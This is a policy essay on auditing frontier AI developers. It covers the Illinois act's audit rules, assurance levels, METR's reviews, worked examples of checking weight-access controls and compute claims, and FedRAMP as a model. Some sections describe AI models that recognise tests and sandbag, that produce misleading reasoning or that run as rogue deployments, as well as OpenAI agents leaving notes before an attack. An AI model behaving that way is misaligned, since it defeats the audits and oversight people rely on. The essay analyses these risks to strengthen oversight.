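State officials receive the same redacted audit report as the public. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) says that developers must give officials a copy on request, but under the act that copy comes "with redactions". California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have let the attorney general demand the full report. The Illinois audit clause gives officials no direct right to the full text, though they might obtain it through a subpoena or a lawsuit. The act's drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some unredacted reports, because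 another clause exempts those "in the possession of" the state from public-records requests.

Redaction could hide the most serious findings. Suppose an auditor finds that 300 employees can copy an unreleased model's weights, although the framework allows only 30. The developer could plausibly redact the numbers on cybersecurity grounds. Officials would then have to decide whether to investigate without knowing whether the excess was three people or 270. Letting a few officials read the full report would add little risk, because the act already requires the state to set up a confidential channel for developers' summaries of risk from internal use.

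### Companies that say they are not covered

As in the other two states, nobody outside a company has to check its decision that it is not a large frontier developer.

The closest thing to a check is a disclosure statement like New York's, which large developers must renew every year. The statement doesn't have to include training compute or revenue, so outsiders will be able to see which companies have filed from the agency's published list, but they won't be able to tell whether an unlisted company should have filed.

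The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, as in New York. Over a full year that comes to $365,000, or about 0.07% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. The penalty clause refers to a "large frontier model", a term the act never defines, so a company might have grounds to contest the penalty.

It is unclear which companies the act covers. Akerman's dozen companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but Epoch AI's public estimates from May 2026 placed only models from xAI and OpenAI above the compute threshold. Crowell & Moring cites projections that about 30 models will exceed the threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. If a company miscounts, the evidence will most likely come from an employee. The act bars frontier developers from retaliating against staff who manage the risk of critical safety incidents and report a violation to the state.

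### The first audit and the missing standards

An auditor who started in January 2028 would have little to examine, because the duty to follow a framework begins that month. The auditor could check that the framework covers all ten topics and that the company has set up the controls it describes, but would need months of records to tell whether those controls work. The company's 2027 transparency reports would help. Records from California, which has required frameworks since 2026, would also help, but the Illinois act does not require the auditor to consult them.

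The act doesn't specify what period an audit must cover, so a developer that wanted a useful first report could hire its auditor early in 2028 and ask for a conclusion on the whole year. Levi and colleagues suggest a trial audit before the duty begins, which would also reveal any promises too vague to check.

Auditors must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are rules for auditing financial statements, including rules on planning, evidence and independence. They could help an auditor decide how many access requests to sample, but not whether one day of testing for biological risk was enough.

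The act doesn't name another standard or expressly authorise the agency to write audit rules. Auditors could use an existing standard, such as those accountants use to check non-financial claims, but two auditors could choose different standards and both argue that they had complied. The NYU Stern Center suggests that the agency publish non-binding guidance on what makes an audit adequate.

### What happens after a bad audit

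Illinois has the same maximum penalties as New York, $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois also applies them to a large developer that fails to have an audit.

An unfavourable report doesn't itself trigger a penalty or prevent the developer from releasing a model. The act also sets no penalty for an auditor who signs a careless report. The audit's main legal effect is to produce evidence. Cooley warns its clients that audit reports could become "roadmaps for regulators" and evidence in investigations and lawsuits. The attorney general needs such evidence to enforce the promises in a framework, but the prospect of a lawsuit gives developers another reason to redact heavily.

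### Replacing the state audit with a federal one

Section 17 lets a developer comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead of the Illinois act, once the agency has designated the federal document as equivalent. The main conditions are that its incident reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, that it aims to detect or reduce catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way, and that it requires independent third-party audits that are at least substantially equivalent. California and New York have similar clauses, but theirs do not require the federal document to include audits, as Morrison Foerster points out.

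Illinois requires a federal audit to cover slightly more than the state's own audit of Section 10. The federal audit must also cover the developer's reporting of critical safety incidents.

No current federal programme appears to qualify. Executive Order 14409 requires neither audits nor incident reports, and the audits that six companies promised the White House in September are only an industry commitment. Latham & Watkins suggests that a future federal framework could qualify if it added audits, incident reporting and risk assessment.

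A developer that chose the federal route and then broke the federal rule would violate the Illinois act. Akerman notes that the state's attorney general could therefore enforce federal requirements that the federal government chose not to enforce. The clause accepts guidance documents as well as laws, so a non-binding federal standard could become binding on a developer that opted into it.

The federal government might instead try to block the act. It joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's 2024 AI law, which the state repealed before it took effect. Akerman thinks the Illinois act could face challenges over compelled speech, vague wording and burdens on interstate commerce, but thinks they can be overcome. The act requires mostly factual disclosures and doesn't favour Illinois companies over others.

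### The case for the bill

The bill's Senate sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, gave Moore (2026) the main argument for audits in *Behind the scenes of Illinois’ AI regulatory negotiations*: "We need to have outside reporting rather than reporting from within". Its House sponsor, Daniel Didech, compared the bill to the safeguards that governments introduced for cars, electricity and air travel. Akerman reports that Didech would have preferred a federal law but said Congress had not acted. Lawmakers estimated that Illinois, California and New York together make up about 40% of the American AI market, enough to set a national standard.

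Anthropic and OpenAI both supported SB 315, which came out of negotiations that involved both companies. In April, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic had favoured a bill that would have required public safety and child protection plans and made developers liable for serious harm to children. OpenAI had backed another bill, which did not cover children's safety. Anthropic's Cesar Fernandez told WIRED that SB 315 would help "establish a baseline that every leading AI developer is expected to meet" (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America’s Strongest AI Safety Bill*). OpenAI's Ann O'Leary said that the country should ultimately have national standards, but that state laws were creating "a de facto nationwide approach" in the meantime.

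Both companies also had commercial reasons to support the law. Similar state laws are easier to follow than differing ones, and companies that already publish frameworks have less new work to do than rivals that don't. Their support suggests that they expect to find auditors, since they would face the penalties if they couldn't. It is weaker evidence that the audits will be demanding, because each company will write most of the rules for its own audit.

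### The trade groups and the supply of auditors

Several trade groups wanted the audit removed or delayed. Writing for NetChoice in *Illinois SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, Bos (2026) asked Pritzker to veto the bill or at least strike Section 10(d). She argued that companies would have to hire "non-existent auditors to perform undefined audits against non-existent standards". TechNet, a coalition of technology executives, objected that private firms would have to make "highly subjective determinations" about safety. The Consumer Technology Association (2026) complained that the bill put the same duties on low-risk models as on dangerous ones.

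*SB 315- Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (Veto Request)* (2026), from CCIA, an association of computer and communications companies, warned of "process for process's sake". CCIA wanted Illinois to study the idea first, as Virginia and Connecticut had decided to do. Virginia's study will examine whether objective measures of AI risk exist and whether the state could license organisations to verify AI systems.

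Companies with less than $500 million in revenue don't have to be audited, which weakens Bos's argument that compliance costs would fall hardest on start-ups. TechNet's point about subjective judgements would apply more strongly if auditors had to decide whether a model is safe, rather than whether a company kept its promises. Even so, the phrase "substantially complied" leaves the auditor a good deal of discretion.

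The dispute over whether there will be enough auditors is harder to settle. Didech said lawmakers had looked into the market and found "a developing robust ecosystem" of small specialist firms, as well as large accounting firms that could do the work, according to Capitol News Illinois' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*. Lawmakers nevertheless moved the start date from 2027 to 2028. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage at first, because traditional auditors may know too little about AI safety, while safety researchers may lack audit experience or not be independent enough. The act allows teams that combine the two groups, which could solve part of this problem.

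Demand will also be small. If each audit took ten people three months, auditing a dozen companies would take about 30 person-years of work a year, which a few firms could supply. The NYU Stern Center adds that the delay until 2028 gives auditors time to prepare and that the law itself will encourage them to prepare. Firms have little reason to train AI auditors before anyone has to hire them, so a study alone would probably not create the market that the trade groups say is missing. The supply of auditors will be tested before 2028, because the six companies in the White House agreement have promised to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. If they succeed, it will be hard to argue that no auditors exist, although some of the auditors might not meet the Illinois rules on competence and financial interests.

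The trade groups have a stronger argument about audit quality. Because auditors need no certification, a developer can choose the least demanding firm that plausibly meets the act's description, and the public will see only a redacted version of that firm's work. Illinois could start licensing auditors, as Virginia is considering, without postponing the audits.

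## How outside assessors audit a frontier developer

Illinois will require yearly audits from 2028, but auditors have no agreed method. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposed a method in January. Its authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which assess frontier models. These staff know the work first-hand, and their organisations could gain business if audits became compulsory.

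Under the proposal, an auditor verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates the developer's systems and practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Both tasks require confidential information. The audit covers deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, theft or tampering, and social harms such as emotional dependence on chatbots. The frontier laws of California and New York do not cover social harms. The proposal is designed for closed models, and only part of it applies to open ones.

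### Auditing the whole company

An auditor can be right about a model and wrong about the company that built it. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error" and describe four common forms:

- The auditor tests the best-known product while a riskier research model runs inside the company.
- The company changes a filter or adds a tool after the test, so customers use a different system.
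- A model that behaves safely in a single chat causes harm as part of an agent that takes hundreds of steps.
- The public product is secure, but the servers that store the model's weights are not.

The Hugging Face attack shows why audits should cover unreleased models. It involved one from OpenAI that an audit of public products would have missed.

The auditor examines models and software, computing hardware, and how the company makes decisions. Hardware records can reveal a training run that the company did not disclose. Release checklists and staff interviews help the auditor judge how far to trust the other documents. On a fixed budget, however, covering more areas means examining each in less depth. The paper accepts that an audit may focus on one area, provided the report states which assumptions link that area to the company as a whole.

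### Four levels of assurance

The paper defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). At the lower levels, the auditor relies more on what the company says. Each higher level also gives the auditor more access. With black-box access, the auditor can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while white-box access includes the model's weights and internal calculations.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | Main access | What the audit can still miss |
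|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Black-box access to several versions, written reasoning, the option to switch off some filters, a few internal documents | Abilities that need skilled testing to bring out; gaps between documents and practice; any deliberate concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; $1 million or more | Partial access to internals, samples of training logs, records of computing use and decisions, interviews across the company | Problems outside the samples; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud |
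| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | White-box access to all models, continuous monitoring, authority to examine anything | Collusion, or tampering with the monitoring system or hardware |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Tamper-evident logs, hardware inspections, unannounced visits, several independent teams | Entirely new methods of evasion |

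An AAL-1 auditor might conclude that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. An AAL-2 auditor could add that it had reproduced the company's own tests and confirmed that staff followed the release procedure. Only an AAL-3 auditor could state that the company had no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. AAL-1 work resembles an evaluation with some document review more than a financial audit, and they concede that some professions would not count it as an audit. They expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-2026. They thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon.

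The Illinois law doesn't specify a level. It seems to allow an audit based on documents alone, which would lack even the model testing in AAL-1. The cost estimates are very uncertain, but an AAL-2 audit could cost about as much as the state's $1 million maximum penalty for a first violation. A company that cared only about money would have little reason to buy a thorough audit the first time.

### Who pays the auditor

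A lead auditor should own no shares in the developer, and everyone else on the team should disclose any they hold. The paper also calls for waiting periods when people move between auditors and developers, and for a strict separation between auditing and consulting.

No client should provide a large part of an auditor's income. In other industries the usual limit is 10% or 15% of yearly fees. A single $1 million audit would make up 20% of revenue at a specialist firm that earns $5 million a year. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that the limit may have to be higher for AI because there are so few frontier developers. They would also let recent employees of a developer work on narrow technical tasks, but not lead the audit, because excluding them entirely could leave too few experts.

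A fee that doesn't depend on the result is necessary but not enough, because the auditor may still hope for next year's contract. The paper discusses payment by insurers, customers, a regulator-run fund or an industry levy. It doesn't choose between them, but calls for progress on alternatives by the end of 2026. At AAL-3, it would require someone other than the developer to pay.

A levy would address the problem most directly if the regulator also assigned the auditors, because a developer could then not reward a lenient firm or drop a strict one. Insurers have a financial interest in accurate results, but some are excluding AI harms from their policies and so have little reason to pay for audits. Six developers have promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. If they choose and pay the auditors themselves, the audit market will start with the arrangement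 that the paper proposed replacing.

### Obstacles the proposal admits

According to the paper, detailed audit criteria are lacking and many developers' claims are vague. A detailed checklist would make audits easier to compare, but companies could learn to satisfy it without reducing the risk, and it might be out of date within months.

Under one proposal, a non-profit body would set standards and inspect the auditors, and the government would have final approval of its rules. The body would be modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which the United States created after accounting scandals such as Enron. The new body could revoke an auditor's accreditation, which would give auditors a reason to resist pressure from clients.

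Qualified assessors are scarce. The paper estimates that specialised non-profits and government institutes together have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety assessment. It puts METR at 21 to 50 people and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. These organisations are far smaller than the companies they assess, so the threat of a lawsuit might deter them from examining the riskiest systems. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who follow good practice, but warns against leaving nobody liable for harm.

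The most difficult obstacle is confirming that the evidence is complete, because an auditor can examine every document it receives and still not know what is missing. An employee could carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, or switch off a safeguard in a moment. Rewards for whistleblowers and a full account of computing use would help, but neither would prove that nothing is hidden.

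### What internal auditors can add

Some of these problems are easier for a company's own auditors. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests a team that reports directly to the board and examines models, the systems around them, and governance.

| Area | Example of what the team checks | How quickly the result becomes outdated | Cost and disruption |
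|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Whether tests reveal dangerous abilities and filters block harmful answers | Fast | High |
| Systems | Whether logs, access rules and incident response work in practice | More slowly | Medium |
| Governance | Whether the right people approve releases and can stop them | Slowest | Low |

Developers already focus mostly on models, where assessment results go out of date fastest. One paper finds little evidence that current checks cover company-wide governance or compliance with developers' safety frameworks. An internal team could examine these areas every quarter, or continuously, without sending confidential files outside the company.

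An internal auditor who regularly tested OpenAI's monitoring would have had several chances to find the notes its agents exchanged before the attack on Hugging Face, while an outside auditor who came once a year might have had none.

The company can also hire outside specialists to work under an internal chief auditor. Gomez and colleagues favour this mix because the internal staff can handle the most sensitive material while the specialists add expertise and credibility. They discuss limiting the specialists' access by role or by time, or having them work in a controlled room from which they can't remove data.

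Brundage and colleagues consider internal audit insufficient for public assurance because the internal team works for the company. An outside auditor can still use that team's work by repeating a sample of its tests. If the results match, the auditor can spend more time on areas that the internal team did not examine or might find awkward to criticise.

### METR's reviews and other pilots

METR has moved from testing models towards reviewing developers' arguments about risk. In October 2025, it reviewed an Anthropic report arguing that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible (METR, 2025). Sabotage here means actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

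Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report and an internal team's draft critique, answered written questions, and made key employees available for interviews, according to METR (2025). METR could therefore tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this review among the first AAL-1 audits, although three of their co-authors work at METR. METR cautioned that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

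A second review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), covered Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. It found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly but needed more analysis in places. METR examined a version dated 11 February and another it received on 3 March. It expected the public report to resemble the later version in content, though not necessarily in wording, and promised a further review if any changes affected its opinion.

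In May METR reviewed Anthropic's claims about the risks of AI that automates AI research. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on five non-public passages and on answers to more than two dozen questions. In all three reviews, Anthropic wrote the argument and METR criticised it. This arrangement is efficient because the developer knows its systems best, but a reviewer who starts from the developer's list of risks may overlook a risk that the list omits.

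METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined what harm AI agents could do inside a company, why they might try, and whether they would have the opportunity. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and examine confidential evidence about how the companies control their agents. METR also surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work.

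METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. According to METR (2026), the companies could decide which confidential evidence METR published but had no editorial control. This is a useful compromise, though a company could still remove the evidence behind an unwelcome conclusion. METR expected "rogue deployments", in which agents run outside the company's control, to become substantially harder to stop in the following months. OpenAI's agents began leaving their notes in early May, weeks after the period the report covers. METR tentatively plans to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

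Other pilots were narrower. OpenAI let outsiders criticise drafts of its risk assessment for gpt-oss, an open model, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's systems. Government institutes in Britain and the United States found problems that developers fixed before release. Brundage and colleagues report that assessors generally get their funding from both philanthropy and developers, and usually work under confidential contracts. Outsiders therefore often can't tell what an assessor was allowed to examine or publish.

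All of this remains voluntary. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, can request an outside review of the company's risk reports. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), the trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report.

### Which promises could become shared controls

If every developer makes different promises, auditors have to design a new set of tests each time. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the policies of twelve companies and found considerable overlap:

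| Commitment | Policies that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight | 12 |
| Updates to the policy | 12 |
| Protection of model weights | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous abilities | 9 |
| A schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping a release | 9 |
| Conditions for stopping development | 8 |
| Tests that bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

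The counts show which subjects recur, but the promises vary widely in strength. Meta's policy limits protection against theft of its most dangerous models to what is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". Anthropic's policy calls for independent checks, including an audit of a sample of its security controls. An auditor can test Anthropic's promise fairly directly, but would have to decide what is practicable for Meta before testing Meta's.

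Protection of model weights is probably the best place to start, because nearly all the companies promise it and computer-security auditors already know how to test access rules. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) breaks the task into specific goals, such as tracking every copy of the weights and preventing unauthorised copying to devices the company does not manage. A shared catalogue could turn these goals into standard controls, as FedRAMP does for cloud services. Tests of a model's full abilities are harder to standardise, but they matter because a weak test can make every later safeguard seem unnecessary.

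### Worked example: a promise about model weights

Suppose a company writes in its framework, "We limit access to unreleased model weights to staff who need it." An auditor can't test this without a rule for deciding who needs access, so the company first has to turn the promise into a control.

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Control | A manager outside the requester's team must approve a written reason before access begins. Access ends after 90 days unless the manager renews it, and within one day if the person leaves the project. |
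| Evidence requests | Permissions exported directly from the storage servers, approval records, dates when staff changed jobs, download logs, and a list of every copy of the weights |
| Sample test | The auditor picks 60 of the year's 1,200 access grants at random and compares each with the approval and staff records. |
| Result | 57 grants followed the rule. Three had no approval. |
| Finding | The control did not work reliably. One team had used a script that bypassed the approval system. The company should correct the script and review every grant it made. |

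The auditor has to draw its sample of grants from the servers. If it started with the approval records, every grant in the sample would have an approval, and it would never find grants that bypassed the approval system. It should also watch the export or run it independently, so that nobody can remove problematic entries first.

Three failures in 60 is 5%, which suggests about 60 failures among all 1,200 grants. But the sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 14%, or roughly 12 to 170 grants. Even if the auditor had found no failures, it could not have concluded that the control always worked. If 5% of all grants broke the rule, a random sample of 60 would still have about a 4.6% chance (0.95^60) of including none of them.

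The cause of the failures is more useful to the auditor than the percentage. Since all three came from one script, the auditor can examine every access grant the script made instead of enlarging the random sample. It can then check the download logs to see whether anyone used the improper access. The finding would be much more serious if a former contractor had copied the weights than if three current researchers had only skipped a form.

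Sampling is less reliable for checking controls on model weights than for checking accounts, because a single stolen copy can defeat the purpose of the control, while a few wrong invoices barely change a company's total sales. To test the controls on copying, the auditor should therefore search all the download logs and ask security specialists to try to remove a harmless dummy file the same size as the weights. If they succeed without setting off an alarm, the control has failed, even if all the approval forms were in order.

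### Worked example: a claim of 9 × 10^25 FLOP

Now suppose a developer says it trained a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, 10% below the threshold in the state laws. Its hardware logs show 30,000 chips running for 90 days. Each chip has a top speed of 10^15 operations a second, and the developer reports that training used 40% of that speed on average. Ninety days is 7,776,000 seconds, so the auditor calculates:

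30,000 × 10^15 × 0.40 × 7,776,000 ≈ 9.3 × 10^25

This is about 4% more than the developer claimed but still below 10^26. The difference could have an innocent explanation, such as time lost when chips failed. The auditor would nevertheless want to know how far each figure could be wrong before the conclusion changed:

| Figure | In the logs | Value at which the total reaches 10^26, with the others unchanged |
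|---|---|---|
| Chips | 30,000 | About 32,150 |
| Average use | 40% | About 42.9% |
| Days | 90 | About 96.5 |

Smaller errors can also add up. If the number of chips, their average use and the training time were each 2.5% higher than recorded, the total would be about 1.005 × 10^26, and the model would be covered.

The auditor can check the chip count against purchase records or cloud invoices, and the dates against records from the software that assigns jobs to chips. Average use is harder to verify. One method is to calculate it from the number of tokens the model processed each second and the number of operations per token. The auditor must also use the right top speed for the chip. Many AI chips run about twice as fast with less precise numbers, so taking the wrong figure from a specification sheet could double the result.

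A correct log of one training run does not establish the model's total computing use, because state law also counts later training. Another six and a half days on the same cluster at the same rate would bring this model to the threshold. The auditor therefore needs a record of all the company's large computing jobs, including those on rented chips. Brundage and colleagues expect that auditors at the lower assurance levels will have to take claims about computing use largely on trust, so the routine audits that seem feasible soon may not be able to settle whether a company near the threshold is covered.

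A sensible auditor would report a range. With a margin of 10% either way, the estimate runs from 8.4 × 10^25 to 1.03 × 10^26, so the evidence doesn't show that the model is exempt. When the range includes the threshold, lawmakers could require the developer either to treat the model as covered or to pay for a closer examination. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25, none of these errors would matter, because even the lowest estimate is more than eight times the threshold.

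### What makes an audit repeatable

An audit is repeatable if another qualified auditor with the same access can follow the same steps and reach a similar conclusion. In the weights example, the second auditor would need the exported list, the method of random selection and the rule for counting a failure. To repeat a model test, the auditor would need the exact model version, the test questions, the tools the model could use, the number of attempts and the scoring rules.

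Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors write down their questions, measures and standards for success before they see any results. Otherwise, an auditor that ran ten versions of a test might report only the one that made the developer look safe. They also propose measuring how often different auditors reach the same conclusion from the same evidence. Wide disagreement would suggest that the result depends more on the choice of auditor than on the developer's conduct.

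Auditors need both a standard set of tests and time to explore, because some useful work can't be scripted in advance. Specialists who try to break a safeguard often succeed by noticing something nobody expected. Another team can repeat the attack from a record of it, but might never have found it independently. If test questions must stay secret from developers, an oversight body could hold them and let a second auditor use them.

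Illinois allows developers to forbid auditors from keeping documents. When a developer does this, a second audit is possible only if the developer is required to preserve those documents and give the second auditor access.

### Models that recognise tests

Even a perfectly repeatable test can give the same wrong result every time if the model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested. It might hold back an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, or refuse a harmful request that it would accept from an ordinary user. A sales department could mislead a financial auditor in a similar way if it knew in advance which invoices the auditor would inspect.

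Testers can reduce the problem by making the tests look more like real work, reading the model's written reasoning for signs that it suspects a test, or examining its internal calculations. They can also train the model briefly on the task. If its score rises sharply, it may have had the ability all along. This method helps reveal what a model can do, but is less useful for predicting what it would choose to do, because the training may change its behaviour.

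A model's written reasoning can also mislead, particularly if the developer has trained the model to produce reasoning that looks harmless. METR's example framework would have the developer tell evaluators whether it trained the model this way and whether it saw signs of sandbagging during training. An auditor could compare those answers with the training records. The auditor could also examine a sample of the model's ordinary work inside the company to see how it behaves when it isn't being tested.

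In January, Brundage and colleagues thought AI systems were at least a few months away from being able to plan in very sophisticated ways to undermine an audit. Those few months have passed. An auditor can still establish that a developer ran its tests and followed its release rules. But if nobody looked for signs that the model recognised the tests, the auditor should not treat a low score as strong evidence that the model is safe.

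### Changes after the audit

Developers can change a system within hours of an audit. They release a major model roughly every 110 days, according to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, so a yearly report could be three models out of date before the next report arrives. Smaller changes matter too, because a new tool might let a model that could only give advice send emails or run programs.

When a document changes, an assessor can simply review both versions, as METR did with the Opus 4.6 report. For changes to a model, Brundage and colleagues propose that each conclusion list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, filters and available tools. If one of these changes materially, the conclusion would lapse or drop to a lower level until the auditor reviews it again. Automated checks could watch for changes, and matters that change more slowly, such as governance, would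 need a thorough review only once or twice a year.

Limiting repeat audits to material changes would be fairer than repeating the whole audit after every update, but a developer that decides which changes are material can classify an important one as minor. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) gives firmer triggers for the developer's own tests, including a doubling of effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) and giving the model new tools. Auditors could adopt the same triggers, so both sides would know in advance when an old conclusion no longer holds.

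### Access to evidence and the dismissals at OpenAI

To protect its secrets, a developer can have auditors work on its premises or on a secure device, and can show different auditors different parts of the evidence. Special hardware can also let an auditor run private tests on a private model without either side seeing the other's data. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small models that were not in commercial use.

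If a developer withholds evidence without a good reason, the auditor should report the gap and draw an unfavourable conclusion from it, as financial auditors may do. Under METR's example framework, the developer promises not to retaliate against assessors for their findings and normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days. These terms protect the assessors but not the employees who supply the evidence.

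A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 showed why that gap matters. The company had brought in METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said on 9 October it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information".

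Korbak said OpenAI told him he was dismissed because of how he communicated with METR, without giving further details. He said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had worked with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring. According to the researchers' letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups, he had removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believed the company had dismissed all three researchers for putting safety before its near-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

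The public evidence does not settle who is right. Korbak could have had permission to speak to METR and still have shared something he should not have, and OpenAI could have applied a real confidentiality rule more harshly because the information was embarrassing. Chan reports that the company did not give more detail about what the researchers had done, so outsiders can't compare their conduct with the policy.

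The effect on future audits is the same whichever account is correct. The researchers feared that the way the company communicated about their dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. An employee who doesn't know which answers might get them fired has good reason to tell an auditor as little as possible, and the auditor may never learn what was left out. The contract could therefore specify in advance whom the auditor may interview, what those people may disclose and who settles disputes about confidential material. It could also forbid the developer from punishing employees for truthful answers within those rules, and require the developer to tell the auditor promptly if it dismisses anyone who supplied evidence.

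## FedRAMP: reusable security controls and accredited assessors

Auditors of frontier developers have no shared list of controls, no accreditation and no agreed report format. The US government has built all three for cloud computing through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP), created in 2011. Before then, each agency vetted cloud services separately, and agencies sometimes interpreted the same security rules differently. According to ProPublica, FedRAMP's principle was "do once, use many times".

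### One control, from catalogue to decision

FedRAMP takes its controls from Special Publication 800-53, a public catalogue maintained by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. The catalogue contains about 1,000 controls and refinements in 20 families, on subjects ranging from passwords to water damage. FedRAMP's older rules, known as Rev5 after the catalogue's fifth revision, require 323 of them for a service that holds moderately sensitive data. A companion volume, SP 800-53A, gives assessors a procedure for each control, which may involve examining documents, interviewing staff or testing the system.

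Control SC-8, for example, requires a provider to protect information in transit. One of its refinements requires encryption, so that anyone who intercepts the data can't read it. If a company wants to sell an email service to the government under Rev5, the control passes through these steps:

1. The company describes in its security plan where data travels and how it encrypts each connection. The whole plan often runs to more than 800 pages.
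2. An accredited assessor reads the plan, interviews the network engineers and captures traffic on a selection of connections. Suppose it finds two internal links carrying email unencrypted.
3. The assessor records the failure, the evidence and the level of risk in a standard report.
4. The company adds the two links to its "plan of action and milestones", a running list of unresolved weaknesses with a deadline for each. Rev5 allows 30 days to fix a high-risk weakness, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one.
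5. An official at the first agency to buy the service decides whether the agency can accept the remaining risk, and signs an authorisation to operate.
6. FedRAMP reviews the documents and lists the service on its public marketplace.
7. A second agency reads the same documents and signs its own authorisation without repeating the tests. The company updates its list of weaknesses every month, and an assessor returns each year.

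The assessor only reports its findings. Each agency decides which risks to accept and remains responsible for them. Reuse also limits what agencies can demand. In a May 2026 preview of its new rules, FedRAMP (2026) barred agencies from adding security requirements for a certified service unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need for them.

### Who checks the assessors

Illinois lets each developer decide whether its auditor is competent, whereas FedRAMP (2026) accepts work only from assessors accredited by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA), a private non-profit. A2LA examines every assessor once a year and fully reassesses it every two years. If an assessor does not correct any faults within 75 days, the public marketplace lists it as "in remediation". FedRAMP can also withdraw its recognition of an assessor, and a second withdrawal is permanent.

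Assessors that advise a provider on a service as consultants must wait two years before assessing it. FedRAMP treats work by unqualified staff as invalid. Assessors must also complete at least two assessments every two years to stay in practice. That minimum would be workable for frontier AI. Yearly audits of 12 developers would total 24 every two years, enough to keep up to 12 firms qualified.

Accreditation would be harder to copy than these rules on conduct, because A2LA judges an assessor's work against written standards that AI auditing partly lacks. An accreditor could check whether an AI auditor keeps good records and avoids conflicts of interest, but it would have no settled standard for judging the auditor's tests for biological risk.

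### The backlog and how FedRAMP cleared it

FedRAMP (2025) described itself as "operating in crisis" in late 2024. Just over 350 services had completed the process in 13 years, and nearly 90 were waiting, but the programme planned to finish only 50 in the coming year. The final stage alone took more than a year and sometimes almost two. A new company that managed to find an agency sponsor could expect the whole process to take two to three years.

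Costs are less certain. The GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, collected estimates in 2024 ranging from tens of thousands to millions of dollars, but found little data on actual spending. It also found that nine agencies were using cloud services without FedRAMP authorisation, although government policy required it.

FedRAMP then became much faster. It completed 144 authorisations in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025 and eliminated the backlog. In August 2025, the General Services Administration, which runs the programme, said that authorisation time had fallen from more than a year to about five weeks (GSA, 2025).

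Part of this gain came from a narrower review. FedRAMP moved nearly all its staff to the backlog, and its board let them focus on whether agencies had enough information to judge the risks, instead of trying to eliminate every risk. By ProPublica's count, FedRAMP had only about two dozen employees left, and its yearly budget of $10 million was the lowest in a decade. People who had worked for FedRAMP called it little more than a rubber stamp. GSA replied that its role was "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies the information to decide.

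This division of labour works only if agencies use the information, and many lack the staff for a thorough review. In June 2026 the GAO recommended that the State Department, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration fully implement continuous monitoring of their cloud services (Edwards, 2026, *GAO Offers Recommendations to Strengthen Federal Cloud Security Practices*).

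It is also hard to tell how much work reuse saves. FedRAMP counted 350 new reuse authorisations in fiscal 2025, fewer than one for each service already on its list. Agencies may have issued others without reporting them. In July 2026 FedRAMP stopped showing reuse figures on its marketplace, so outsiders can no longer follow the main measure of whether the programme achieves its purpose.

### Automated evidence since 2025

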